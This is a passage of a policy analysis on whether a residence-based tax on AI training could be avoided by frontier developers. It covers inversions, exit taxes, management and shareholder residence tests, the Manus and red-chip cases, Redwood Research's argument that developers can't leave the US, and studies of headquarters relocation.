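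A research team is even harder to cover, because employees aren't property. If 200 researchers resign and join a foreign company, that company hasn't acquired anything from the developer, though it may face legal trouble if they bring trade secrets with them. In a similar deal within the United States in 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a model developer, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a license to its models. Inflection continued as a separate company.

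Future training isn't property, which is a problem for a training tax. Most of a developer's current value may be in its customers and existing models, which can stay in the United States while all the training the tax is supposed to cover moves to a foreign company. Congress could add a "successor" rule for training. For example, it could treat a foreign company as American if the company received a resident developer's weights or most of its research staff, and if the developer's owners held more than half of the company, however they acquired their shares. The rule would apply even if those owners bought their shares with new cash, but it would not apply to a foreign company with different owners.

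### Exit taxes

When a company or its assets leave a country's tax reach, an exit tax applies to gains the company has made on paper but not yet turned into cash. Countries that determine residence by where a company is managed particularly need one, because a board can start meeting somewhere else. The 2016 EU directive that required CFC rules also requires every member state to have an exit tax. A company moving to another EU country can pay the tax over five years.

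Exit taxes are especially important in Europe because EU law leaves less room for American-style anti-inversion rules. Marples and Gravelle say that Britain could not have such rules under the EU's rules on free movement. A European government may therefore have to let a developer leave, but it can tax the gains the developer made while resident.

The United States has no single exit tax on companies. However, CBO explains that if an inversion moves assets from the American company to its new foreign parent, the law treats the transfer as a sale, and the company owes tax on the gain. For a successful AI developer, that gain could be very large, even if the developer has never made a profit.

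Say the $600 billion developer owns weights, code and research methods worth $400 billion, and has already deducted the full cost of creating them. It also has $30 billion of past losses that it can normally set against future income. If it transfers this property to a foreign parent, it has a taxable gain of $400 billion. At 21%, the tax would be $84 billion, which its past losses would reduce by $6.3 billion to $77.7 billion.

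If the former owners held between 60% and 80% of the new parent, the losses wouldn't help. Under the U.S. Code, the old American company's taxable income can't be less than its gain from such transfers for ten years after the deal, so it would owe the full $84 billion. It couldn't use research credits against the tax either. As calculated earlier, a developer spending $10 billion a year on training would save at most $10 billion in present value by moving the company, so the tax would far exceed the savings.

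Companies know this and avoid moving valuable assets. In a share exchange, the developer's property stays in the old American company, so there's no sale to tax. The foreign parent could then pay the American company to do research for it, as other Alphabet companies pay DeepMind, and own the resulting models. The exit tax wouldn't apply to those models because the American company would never have owned them.

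The parent would still need the old methods and weights to get started. It could license them, but license fees also count towards the ten-year tax if the former owners hold between 60% and 80%. The tax authority would insist on a market price, and the developer would have an incentive to argue that last year's methods were worth little, which might be true in AI. The faster old models lose value, the less an exit tax can collect before the business has effectively moved.

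### What the shareholders pay

Shareholders who exchange their shares in an inversion generally owe capital gains tax as if they had sold them, even though they receive new shares rather than cash. They can't claim a loss if the old shares have fallen in value. People who hold shares through American retirement accounts typically owe nothing, and neither do most foreign investors.

Suppose American investors who pay capital gains tax own half of the $600 billion developer. They paid $20 billion for shares now worth $300 billion, so at a 20% rate they would owe $56 billion on their $280 billion gain. Much of this isn't an extra cost, because they would have paid tax when they sold. If they had planned to sell in five years, a $56 billion bill then would be worth about $35 billion today at the 10% discount rate used earlier, so paying now would cost them about $21 billion more.

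That is still more than the $10 billion the whole company could save. But if its training bill grew to $40 billion a year and stayed there, a 10% residence tax would cost $4 billion a year, or $40 billion in present value. Avoiding the tax would benefit the shareholders as a group. Ignoring the merger partner's owners' share, the taxable shareholders would gain half of that, $20 billion, but lose $21 billion. The other half would go to retirement funds and foreign investors, who would owe nothing on the exchange. They might want the company to leave while the founders, whose shares cost them almost nothing, wanted it to stay.

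Executives also have a reason to hesitate, because if the former owners hold between 60% and 80%, officers and directors owe a 20% tax on share-based pay from the six months on either side of the inversion. Congress introduced this tax in 2004 at 15% and raised it in 2017. An executive with $500 million of stock options would owe $100 million on top of any income tax.

All of these costs depend on the share price. Some analysts cited by CBO think companies invert more often during recessions because their shareholders have smaller gains to pay tax on. If AI share prices fell by 70%, the investors in the example would have a gain of $70 billion instead of $280 billion, and would owe $14 billion instead of $56 billion. The developer's training tax would stay the same unless the developer also did less training. The taxes on leaving would therefore deter developers least after a crash, and would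 hardly affect a founder choosing where to incorporate a company that isn't worth anything yet.

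## What if the developer was never resident, or is sold to foreign owners?

Section 7874, the American inversion rule, doesn't apply when founders incorporate abroad from the start, because there is no American corporation to take over. It also doesn't apply when a larger foreign company buys an American developer, because the buyer's own shareholders then hold most of the combined group.

### Starting abroad

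Suppose three American founders set up a model developer as a Cayman Islands company and run it from San Francisco. Each founder owns 25%, and outside investors own the rest. The company is foreign under American tax law from its first day, so a simple residence-based tax would not apply to it.

The CFC rule sketched earlier would apply to this company at first. The founders together hold 75%, and each has more than 10%, so each would owe tax on a quarter of the training. If the company spent $40 million on training in its first year, a 10% tax would cost each founder $1 million. But founders of AI companies sell a lot of shares to pay for computing. Once each founder is down to 8%, none counts towards control, and the company stops being a CFC unless a few large American investors hold more than half of it between them. The rule would therefore work best on a small start-up and might stop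 applying before the company trained anything at frontier scale.

*The Rising Tax-Electivity of U.S. Corporate Residence* (Shaviro 2011) begins with Bill Gates, who founded Microsoft in New Mexico in 1975. William Woods, while head of the Bermuda Stock Exchange, claimed that Gates would have been far richer if he had started the company in Bermuda.

Few American founders have followed Woods's advice. Allen and Morse (2013), in *Tax-Haven Incorporation for U.S.-Headquartered Firms*, studied companies that went public in the United States between 1997 and 2010. Of the 918 multinationals they identified with American headquarters, only 27 (2.9%) had incorporated in a tax haven. Other researchers had noticed that incorporation in tax havens was becoming more common among companies going public in the United States. In a blog post on the research, Shaviro (2011) wrote that start-ups from China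 and Hong Kong accounted for almost all of the increase.

These numbers are more reassuring about the income tax than about a training tax. Shaviro mentions two reasons for staying American. Incorporating at home has advantages for a start-up, and the American tax system wasn't very burdensome for a company that placed its valuable international property abroad. A residence-based training tax with a good CFC rule would remove that option. A founder who expected to spend billions on training would have a stronger reason to incorporate abroad than the founders in Allen and Morse's sample did.

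The sample also leaves out founders who moved abroad themselves. If an American researcher starts a company in London and keeps its headquarters there, the company isn't US-headquartered, so it doesn't appear among the 918. The count ends in 2010, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. *Does Parenting Matter?* (Allen and Morse 2019), a later paper by the same two researchers, tested whether groups with foreign parents reported lower taxes, but it did not count new incorporations.

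### Selling to a foreign company

If a foreign group worth $1.4 trillion buys the $600 billion developer with its own shares, the former owners hold 30% of the combined group ($600 billion ÷ $2 trillion). The penalties in section 7874 start at 60%. If the buyer pays cash, the former owners hold 0%, however small the buyer is. Both stakes are also below the 50% threshold in Sanders's bill, but the bill's separate management test would apply if the buyer's executives ran the group mainly from the United States.

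As in an inversion, the new owner would still have to move the training contracts out of the old American company. It could do this by letting them expire and signing the next ones through a foreign company.

Few owners would sell to a foreign buyer because of a training tax. In the earlier example, escaping a residence-based tax was worth $10 billion to a developer with $10 billion a year of training, so a foreign buyer could pay up to $10 billion more than an American buyer with the same plans. That premium is less than 2% of a $600 billion price.

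The tax could matter more in a merger, when the companies have already decided to combine and only have to choose the parent. Suppose the American developer, with $6 billion of training a year at home and $4 billion abroad, merges with a foreign rival that does $6 billion a year, all outside the United States. The tax has a combined base and a CFC rule. If the developer becomes the parent, the group owes 10% of all $16 billion, or $1.6 billion a year. If the rival becomes the parent and signs the contracts, the group owes tax only on the $6 billion of training inside the United States, or $0.6 billion a year. As long as the rival is large enough to avoid section 7874, making it the parent saves the group $1 billion a year.

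After a cross-border merger, the parent's country may tax profits that the subsidiary's country has already taxed. Huizinga and Voget (2009), in *International Taxation and the Direction and Volume of Cross-Border M&As*, found that a country that imposed more of this second tax was less likely to become the parent's home. They estimated that if the United States stopped taxing its companies' foreign profits, the share of parents located there after such mergers would rise from 53% to 58%.

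That is a modest effect for the repeal of an entire tax. But American companies could put off the old tax for years by leaving profits in their subsidiaries, so it effectively cost them less than the full rate. A developer can't postpone a training tax in the same way, so one of similar size might influence mergers more.

Marian (2015), in *Home-Country Effects of Corporate Inversions*, thinks people draw overly strong policy conclusions from research on inversions, often arguing that the home country loses investment and other economic benefits when a company moves its headquarters for tax reasons. Marian's doubts are a good reason not to assume that jobs leave with the parent company. They are less reassuring about a tax on training, because a country can lose its right to tax training done abroad even if every employee stays.

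Governments can also block a sale. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. A 2018 law extended its powers to some minority stakes in companies with critical technology (Zhou 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). CFIUS would almost certainly review a foreign bid for Anthropic or OpenAI, which makes a takeover a much harder way to avoid the tax than the tax rules alone suggest. It has no comparable power over founders who start a company abroad and build it there.

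### Can a management test fix this?

Shaviro argues that basing residence on incorporation increasingly makes it a matter of choice, but only for new investment. Investors now buy shares across borders easily, so a new company can raise money wherever it incorporates. In his summary of the paper, Shaviro (2011) describes the money already invested in existing American companies as "effectively trapped", because a company can hardly leave for tax purposes unless new owners genuinely buy it.

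If every company could freely choose its residence, a tax on residents would be voluntary and collect almost nothing. Shaviro (2016) notes in *The Rising Tax-Electivity of U.S. Corporate Residence* that such a tax would also do no harm, in reply to complaints that worldwide taxation hurts the American economy. Critics of a residence-based training tax likewise can't argue both that every company will escape it and that it will cripple American AI. Shaviro expects companies to remain only partly free to choose, so the effects of a residence-based tax depend on what constrains them.

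The incorporation rule can also tie a company to the United States for reasons that have little to do with its later business. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss each other's work, gives the example of a 19-year-old who incorporates a company in Texas from a dorm room. If the company becomes a multinational, that decision can keep its profits in the American tax system permanently.

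The article under review, *Jurisdiction to Tax Corporations* (Marian, 2013), proposed replacing the incorporation rule. A company would be American if its shares were listed for public trading in the United States or if its central management and control were there. Shaviro (2013) suggested two possible responses to foreign mergers. One was a smaller change that would keep the incorporation rule but also treat companies with American headquarters as American. The other was to reduce the extra tax that comes with being American.

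Fleming, Peroni and Shay (2017) would instead treat a foreign corporation as American if US residents owned at least half of its shares, by votes or value. Shareholders would count even if they owned less than 10%, so US residents with 9% each could make a company American even though it isn't a controlled foreign corporation (CFC).

The table shows what happens if a country keeps the incorporation test and adds one of the others.

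| Developer's parent company | Incorporation only | With a management test | With a shareholder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman company, American owners, run from San Francisco | Foreign | American | American |
| Cayman company, American owners, run from London | Foreign | Foreign | American |
| Norwegian company, foreign owners, run from Oslo | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign |
| Delaware company, American owners, run from London | American | American | American |

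The management test would treat a Cayman company run from San Francisco as a US resident, unless its executives moved abroad. Suppose a developer could save $1 billion a year in tax by moving ten senior executives to London while its researchers stayed in California. Paying each executive an extra $10 million a year to live there would cost $100 million a year, a tenth of the tax saved.

If the test depends on where the board meets, avoiding it may be even cheaper. Counter Tax's *Corporate Tax Residency and Central Management* quotes a complaint that the test from the De Beers case has become a "tax-planning device". Courts usually examine each company in a group separately, so a subsidiary with its own directors abroad can be resident abroad even if it mostly does what the parent wants. Tax authorities can challenge such arrangements, but they may have little legal guidance. Israel treats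 a foreign company as resident if its business is managed and controlled from Israel, but according to PwC's *Corporate residence*, neither the legislation nor the Israeli courts have directly defined "management and control".

Bloomberg Tax published a defense of the incorporation test as simple, objective and difficult to manipulate. This is compatible with Shaviro's criticism, because he is concerned with the founders' original choice of where to incorporate. A country could use the incorporation test for certainty and add a management test for companies that made that choice mainly on paper.

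The country could also make the management test stricter by counting where the researchers work. A developer would then find it much harder to become foreign, but if it did leave, the country would lose the researchers as well as the tax. Marian's stock-market test avoids this problem, because a developer that wanted American investors would have to accept American residence. But the test would not cover a developer that stayed private, and it could make Alibaba an American company, because Alibaba's shares trade in New York.

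Elkins's *The Elusive Definition of Corporate Tax Residence* examines the competing tests, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Corporate Tax Residence Is a Myth* (2017) presents his conclusion that a better definition won't solve the problem. He may be right if the goal is to find a company's one true home. A training tax can use a less ambitious test, such as one that is expensive to avoid and identifies developers the government can make pay. None of the tests covers a foreign-owned developer run from Oslo, and there seems to be little reason for an American residence-based tax to do so.

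### Cayman parents and Manus

Chinese AI companies provide the best recent evidence on foreign parent companies. Many Chinese start-ups have a "red-chip" structure, in which a company registered abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, controls the business in China through shares or contracts. They use it mainly to raise money from foreign investors and sell shares in Hong Kong or New York. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, has its core research, staff and main business in China, but its investors bought into a Cayman company.

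China's tax law already includes a management test, so a Cayman parent run from Beijing could be a Chinese tax resident. Groups with this structure have generally told investors that they don't think the test applies to them.

Manus went further by closing its Chinese operations and moving its headquarters and core employees to Singapore in the summer of 2025. The company, which began in Wuhan and Beijing, develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

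On April 27, 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that this was the first completed deal China had unwound under its 2021 rules on foreign investment security. The one-sentence order gave no reasons and referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any particular company. O'Melveny, a law firm, took this wording as a sign that the agency was looking beyond the corporate structure.

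Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks the agency put substance over form. Manus's founders, engineers, technology and data had come from China, so on this view it was still a Chinese business after it moved to Singapore. Zhou also suspects that officials saw the move as an attempt to evade Chinese regulation, which would have counted against the deal.

Meta complied, and by early June it had cut Manus off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus's original investors, including Tencent, then planned to buy it back for $2 billion (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). In October its parent company announced that it was independent again and had raised more than $500 million (S$639 million), according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises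 more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Manus had also considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it to sell shares in Hong Kong in 2027 or later.

The case shows that a government can reach a company that has left, but it is a limited precedent for a tax. China blocked the sale about ten months after Manus had moved. If China had been taxing training by residence, it would probably have lost its claim on Manus's new training when the management left, and undoing the sale would not have restored that claim. The agency also had to forbid only one transaction, whereas a tax authority needs a taxpayer, an amount and a rule that companies can apply in advance. "Chinese in substance" is too vague to be such a rule. Manus is known for coordinating several models, so it may have had little training to tax.

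China has since moved closer to controlling relocation itself. Rules announced in June give the authorities broad powers over cross-border movements of capital and personnel, according to CNA's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments* (2026). These powers could apply to a research team that resigns and moves abroad, a case American inversion rules don't cover.

In November, China's securities regulator told law firms that red-chip companies founded after new listing rules took effect in 2023 must make their parent company Chinese before they can sell shares outside the mainland. The guidance was confidential, and AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026) relies on unnamed sources. But companies were already acting on earlier warnings. The model developer StepFun has been moving its parent back to China. The regulator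 had approved only six red-chip listings in Hong Kong in 2026.

Moonshot is doing the same. It plans to buy back early investors' shares in the Cayman company and have them reinvest the money in its main company in China, according to *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 钛媒体. Moonshot's latest funding round valued it at about $50 billion, and it may try to raise up to $5 billion in Hong Kong in early 2027.

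This is a better precedent for a residence-based tax than Manus. The developers want permission to sell shares, and the regulator can require residence in return. A government that taxed training could attach a similar condition to stock market listings or public contracts. Like Marian's listing test, that condition would have less effect on a developer that could raise enough money privately.

### Two developers, one data center

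Even if no developer moves, a tax on residents also affects who does the training. Economists call a tax system ownership-neutral if it doesn't change who owns what. Desai and Hines (2003) argued in *Evaluating International Tax Reform* that ownership neutrality matters because owners differ in how well they can use an asset. If a tax makes a factory worth more to a foreign company than to a domestic one, the foreign company may buy it even though the domestic one would run it better.

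The same can happen with rented chips. Suppose an American developer and a foreign rival both want a year's use of a data center in Tennessee. After all costs except rent, the American developer expects to earn $1.15 billion from a model trained there, and the rival expects $1.08 billion. Without a tax, the American developer can outbid the rival.

A 10% residence tax on the rent changes the result:

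American developer's highest bid = $1.15 billion ÷ 1.10 = $1.045 billion

The foreign rival pays no tax, so it can still bid up to $1.08 billion, and it wins. The data center is still used for training, but the government collects nothing, and the developer that would have made $70 million more from the machines doesn't get them. If the government also has more influence over its own developers' safety practices than over foreign developers', the tax may increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

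A company's country of residence still affects how much income tax it pays. Markle and Shackelford (2013), in *The Impact of Headquarter and Subsidiary Locations on Multinationals' Effective Tax Rates*, studied 9,022 multinationals from 87 countries between 2006 and 2011. Companies with headquarters in Japan, the United States and some high-tax European countries paid substantially higher worldwide tax rates than companies based in tax havens, even though they worked hard to avoid tax. The lower-taxed companies could therefore afford to pay more for the same assets, though the study doesn't show that they bought more as a result.

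Desai and Hines used their argument to support exempting companies' foreign profits, and it is harder to apply to a corrective tax. When a profits tax leads an American company to invest less abroad, a foreign company may take over the investment, and the effect on the world depends mainly on whether the new owner runs it as well. A government that thinks a training run is dangerous wants fewer such runs, whoever owns them. But it gains nothing if the tax just shifts the same run to a foreign developer, so it has its own reason to want a tax that is neutral between owners.

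A combined base restores that neutrality inside the country. Both developers in Tennessee would owe 10%, so the rival's highest bid would fall to about $0.98 billion and the American developer would win again. The Cayman company managed from San Francisco would owe the same tax as a Delaware company on any training run in Tennessee, so its founders would save tax only on training abroad.

If the data center is in Norway, the American developer still owes the tax on a combined base and the foreign rival doesn't. The rival outbids the American developer for the machines by the same margin as in Tennessee under the residence tax. Desai and Hines's standard allows one solution, which is for every country to tax its own companies' worldwide activity in the same way, so that the rival pays at home what the American developer pays. Without such an agreement, a Chinese developer that trains in China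 owes nothing to the United States on any of the three bases, even if millions of Americans use its models.

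## Would frontier developers leave in practice?

A developer can leave a country physically, by moving its chips, researchers and training elsewhere, or on paper, through an inversion that moves only the parent company and the training contracts. Moving on paper is enough to escape a residence-based tax, but a developer that wants to escape a government's control has to move physically. People who predict that AI companies will or won't leave the United States often don't say which move they mean.

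### Could the president stop a developer from leaving?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily block a frontier developer's departure and probably would. The essay's hypothetical company wants to be free of American control altogether, perhaps because of new regulation or a political dispute, so it would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including its models' weights.

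The president already has two legal tools to stop developers from leaving, and neither requires a vote in Congress. The first is export control. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export, even if the company keeps the chip. The second is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and Redwood Research thinks the loss of American control over frontier AI would probably qualify. People who broke these rules could go to prison, and banks, cloud companies and shippers that helped them would also face penalties.

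A developer couldn't leave secretly either. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would also have to know about the plan.

The developer could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood Research expects that it would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. It would lose its American data centers and struggle to replace them, because chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, and the US government could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied the company. Every major bank wants to do business in the United States, so the developer might have trouble even paying salaries. Its researchers would remember a lot, but probably not enough to catch up with the rivals that stayed.

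This is a convincing account of a sudden physical departure. One objection is that the government may be less protective than Redwood Research assumes, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China. Redwood Research replies that chip sales leave the profits and jobs with American companies, and that the government can stop the sales later but can hardly order a departed developer to return.

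A slow departure is harder to rule out. A developer that builds each new data center abroad doesn't have to export the chips it already has, and those chips lose most of their importance within a few years. Redwood Research expects a backlash against a slow departure too. But the US government has encouraged some building abroad. President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The government would still have some control because it can restrict exports of new chips to those sites.

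The law on model weights is also less settled than the law on chips. Redwood Research writes that moving the intellectual property would be illegal, but that depends on which controls are in force, and American export controls have mostly covered hardware. In 2020 federal judges stopped the Trump administration from using IEEPA to ban the video app TikTok, partly because the act protects the exchange of "informational materials". A developer might argue that the same protection covers weights, although weights are very different from videos.

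The US government recently restricted new Anthropic models, which shows that it is willing to act against a developer. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded in June 2026 by warning against relying too much on American providers (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). The US government would presumably also try to restrict the models of a developer that was preparing to leave the country.

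### Moving only the parent company

Frontier developers don't need to own data centers, so one could move its legal seat to Europe and keep renting computing in the United States. Redwood Research accepts that this is possible, but its essay doesn't count the move as really leaving, because a company that relies on American cloud providers would still be under the U.S. government's influence.

For tax purposes, the developer may have left the United States. If American tax law treats the new parent as foreign, the United States can no longer tax that parent's training in Norway on the basis of residence, even if most of the group's chips are in Tennessee. The strongest parts of Redwood Research's argument are about losing chips, banks and research, and they don't apply to this developer because it keeps all three.

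IEEPA could still apply. A deal in which American shareholders swap their shares for those of an Irish company is a transaction with a foreign interest, and Redwood Research points out that the act covers such deals even when no chips move. According to the essay, the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs doesn't change this, because tariffs are taxes and blocking a deal isn't. But the president would have to explain what the foreign threat was, even though the weights, researchers and machines were all staying in California.

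About 60 inversions had taken place by 2015, and past governments fought them mainly with tax rules and public criticism. A president might well treat a frontier developer more severely than a maker of industrial equipment, but a president who disliked the training tax could let the company leave. Congress shouldn't design a residence-based tax on the assumption that every future president will use emergency powers to protect the tax.

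| Obstacle | Moving chips, staff and training | Moving only the parent's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Could stop the move | No effect, because the chips stay |
| Emergency powers | Could freeze money and assets | Could block the share exchange, but the threat is harder to show |
| Loss of American computing | Severe | None, unless the government retaliates |
| Loss of banks and investors | Severe if the government imposes sanctions | Small, unless the government retaliates |
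| Anti-inversion rules and taxes on shareholders | None, if the parent stays American | The main obstacle |
| Finding a suitable country | Needs power, chips and some independence from Washington | Needs a company register and a tolerable tax system |

The last row matters more than it may seem. Very few countries are both rich enough to host a frontier developer and independent enough to resist American pressure. Redwood Research expects the United States to pressure its allies, as it did when it used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. Canada or Britain might therefore be a poor place to escape American power, but either could still be a good place to register a parent company.

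### Where the computing is

The United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025, and the European Union had less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the one site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Reliable figures for each developer are harder to find, but Redwood Research notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, their main suppliers, have almost all of their AI data centers in the United States.

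A developer that wanted to move most of its training abroad this year would therefore find few data centers to rent and would have to wait for new ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, not counting any delay from the war with Iran, and 24 months in the United States. Projects take two to three years in most of the other countries they studied, and Germany is the slowest.

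They also built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center, which is large but too small for frontier training. In the United States, such a data center is worth about $10 billion over its life. The model lets us roughly compare the cost of a tax with the cost of waiting.

| Change to an American data center | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
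| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Loss of the immediate deduction for equipment | $61 million |

The bottom row shows roughly what Senator Warner's bill would do. If going abroad delayed a data center by even three months, the delay would cost nearly three times as much as the bill would.

Wyden's tax would cost more. The data center in the model earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, or about $2.4 billion a year. A 3% tax on receipts would start at $72 million a year and take more than seven years to cost as much as a one-year delay. A 10% territorial tax on training would start at $240 million a year if a developer rented the whole data center for training, and it would exceed the cost of the delay in less than two and a half years. This fits the earlier conclusion that developers might tolerate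 Wyden's tax but not a corrective one.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant information is private. Their rankings are also sensitive to small changes. The United Arab Emirates and the United States rank highest, but one extra year of delay in the United States would drop it to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Some American counties already have moratoriums on new data centers, according to Brookings, and several states are considering their own. Local opposition could send more training abroad than any of the tax bills in Congress would.

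Training in the Gulf carries security risks. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East, cutting off power and setting off sprinklers that caused water damage. Brookings also warns that a host government could demand access to data, or use the data centers as leverage in a dispute. A developer has to weigh the risk of a frontier model being stolen or lost against a tax saving of a few hundred million dollars a year. Since training doesn't have to be near customers, a developer that considers the Gulf too dangerous can train in Finland or Canada instead.

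### How companies have responded to taxes

The best evidence on parent companies moving comes from Voget's *Headquarter Relocations and International Taxation* (2009), which Dharmapala's survey cites. Voget found that about 6% of multinationals moved their headquarters to another country between 1997 and 2007. He then compared 140 that moved with 1,943 that stayed.

His method compares countries with worldwide income taxes to countries with territorial ones. Companies with lightly taxed foreign subsidiaries owed more tax at home because of them only if the home country had a worldwide tax. These companies moved more often than others only from countries with worldwide taxes. If they were simply more mobile, they should have moved more often from both groups of countries.

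A 10-point increase in the extra tax a company faced in its home country raised its chance of moving by 2.2 percentage points. Among 100 multinationals, about eight would move in a decade instead of six, so more than nine out of ten would stay despite the large tax difference.

Voget also found that companies were more likely to leave after their home country introduced CFC rules. This result appears only when he controls for lasting differences between countries, so it is less solid than the result for the tax itself. It is still a concern for a residence-based training tax, because a CFC rule would stop developers from avoiding the tax through foreign subsidiaries but make leaving more attractive.

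In 2008, the British government proposed stricter controlled foreign company (CFC) rules. That April, the drug company Shire announced that it would move its headquarters from England to Ireland, which had no such rules, and about a dozen companies followed that year. A few departures were enough to make the government shelve the most controversial parts of its plan by June, even though most British multinationals stayed.

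Other studies find a stronger response to tax. Laamanen, Torstila and Simula (2012) studied 52 moves of corporate and regional headquarters between European countries. The Cato Institute published research on companies that moved their headquarters between American states.

| Study | Moves | Tax | Effect of a one-point increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voget | Between countries, 1997–2007 | Home tax on foreign profits | 3.3% more moves |
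| Laamanen and colleagues | Between European countries, 1996–2006 | Corporate tax rate | 6.8% more moves |
| Cato Institute | Between American states, 1998–2018 | State corporate tax rate | 16.8% more moves |

Few companies moved to begin with, so 16.8% more moves is still a small number. The studies also measure different taxes, so the comparison is rough. But companies plausibly move most readily between states, because they face no anti-inversion rules there and their staff need no visas. A state that taxed training by residence should expect more departures than the federal government would.

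The timing of a tax matters too. Huizinga and Voget's study of cross-border mergers found that tax had a much larger effect on the choice of the parent's country than Voget found for relocations in general. Simmler (2017) suggests this is because the companies in the merger study had already decided to combine.

### Companies that moved on paper

Most of the relocations in Voget's sample were foreign takeovers, which changed who owned the company. The classic study of inversions, Desai and Hines's *Expectations and Expatriations* (2002), covers 26 American companies that inverted between 1982 and 2002. Large companies and heavily indebted ones were more likely to invert, and those that did typically had lightly taxed foreign subsidiaries.

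Share prices rose by an average of 1.7% when companies announced that they were leaving. For a developer worth $600 billion, that would be about $10 billion, which is what the hypothetical developer would save by escaping a 10% residence tax on $10 billion of training a year. Relative to its size, this developer would therefore have roughly as much reason to leave as those companies had. Desai and Hines also found that companies tended to leave when their shares were down, at about 88% of the previous year's average. This fits the earlier point that taxes on shareholders deter departures least after a crash.

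The study's main limit is that every company in it left before section 7874 existed, when setting up a new shell company in Bermuda was enough. It shows how much companies wanted to leave when leaving was easy. A wave of inversions through mergers began in 2012, so Voget was too optimistic when he wrote in 2009 that the United States had stopped inversions. He gave part of the credit to a preference for American companies in government purchasing.

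Gunn (2016) found that companies paid about the same American income tax in the three years after an inversion as before. About two-thirds of the gain investors expected came from past and future foreign earnings and from publicity about the deals. A combined base should work much the same way when a company leaves. The result also suggests that young AI developers lack one of the old reasons to invert, because they haven't built up decades of untaxed foreign profits.

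*What Drives Corporate Inversions?* examines 691 inversions from 11 countries between 1996 and 2013, and finds that companies moved to countries with lower taxes but similar standards of corporate governance. Shareholders disliked moves to countries with weak governance. An American developer would therefore be more likely to choose Ireland or Britain than an obscure tax haven.

### Are frontier developers different?

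Applying these averages to frontier developers is risky because there are so few of them. If five developers each had a 6% chance of moving in a decade, the expected number of moves would be 0.3, and a tax that raised the chance to 8.2% would increase it to 0.41. In both cases probably none would move, but a single departure could remove a fifth of the taxpayers and perhaps much more of the revenue.

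The studies also examine taxes on profit, but a developer would owe a training tax even if it made a loss. There is therefore no sensible way to convert a 10% charge on computing costs into Voget's percentage points.

Some evidence suggests that developers would be less likely to move than other companies. In Voget's sample, 66% of the companies that stayed were in high-technology or knowledge-intensive industries, compared with 49% of those that moved. He thinks such companies may need their headquarters close to specialized workers. That seems true of AI developers, but these industries include about two-thirds of all multinationals, so the comparison is only weak evidence about developers. American multinationals also moved less often than most. By his figures, about 3% of them left, compared with about 8% of British ones, even though the United States taxed foreign profits at one of the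 highest rates.

The need for capital also ties developers to the United States, but it wouldn't keep their legal residence there. Venture investment in the United States was nearly six times as large as in Europe in 2025, and a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars can't easily do without American investors. Those investors don't insist on an American parent company, though. They have bought shares in Cayman companies that run Chinese businesses and in Irish companies that used to be American.

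Cloud suppliers such as Amazon or SpaceX can rent machines to an Irish company as easily as to an American one, as long as the government allows it. A developer that depends on American computing can therefore move its legal residence abroad fairly easily, even though relocating physically would be difficult.

Government business is different because officials can care about a supplier's nationality even if nothing else about the supplier has changed. Anthropic faced threats of losing all defense contracts after it disagreed with the Pentagon about how the military could use its models, according to Redwood Research. Anthropic's prospectus lists these clashes as a risk to its wider business, according to IBTimes' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026). If a disagreement over contract terms can lead to this, a developer that moved its parent company abroad to avoid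 an American tax would have to expect worse. This may be the strongest practical reason for an established developer to stay, but it wouldn't deter a start-up with no government customers.

### What developers and critics have said

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it would leave the United States over a training tax. But in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the European Union's planned AI law. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Redwood Research thinks American developers can no longer bargain by threatening to relocate, because the government could call their bluff. That is probably true of threats to move operations, but a threat to move the parent company would be more credible.

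Developers have mostly supported the general idea of sharing AI's gains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a universal basic income could be paid for with taxes on "relevant companies", and OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. But supporting a tax is easy before anyone has drafted it. When The Center Square, a news service, asked the largest AI companies how Sanders's bill would affect them, none replied before its deadline.

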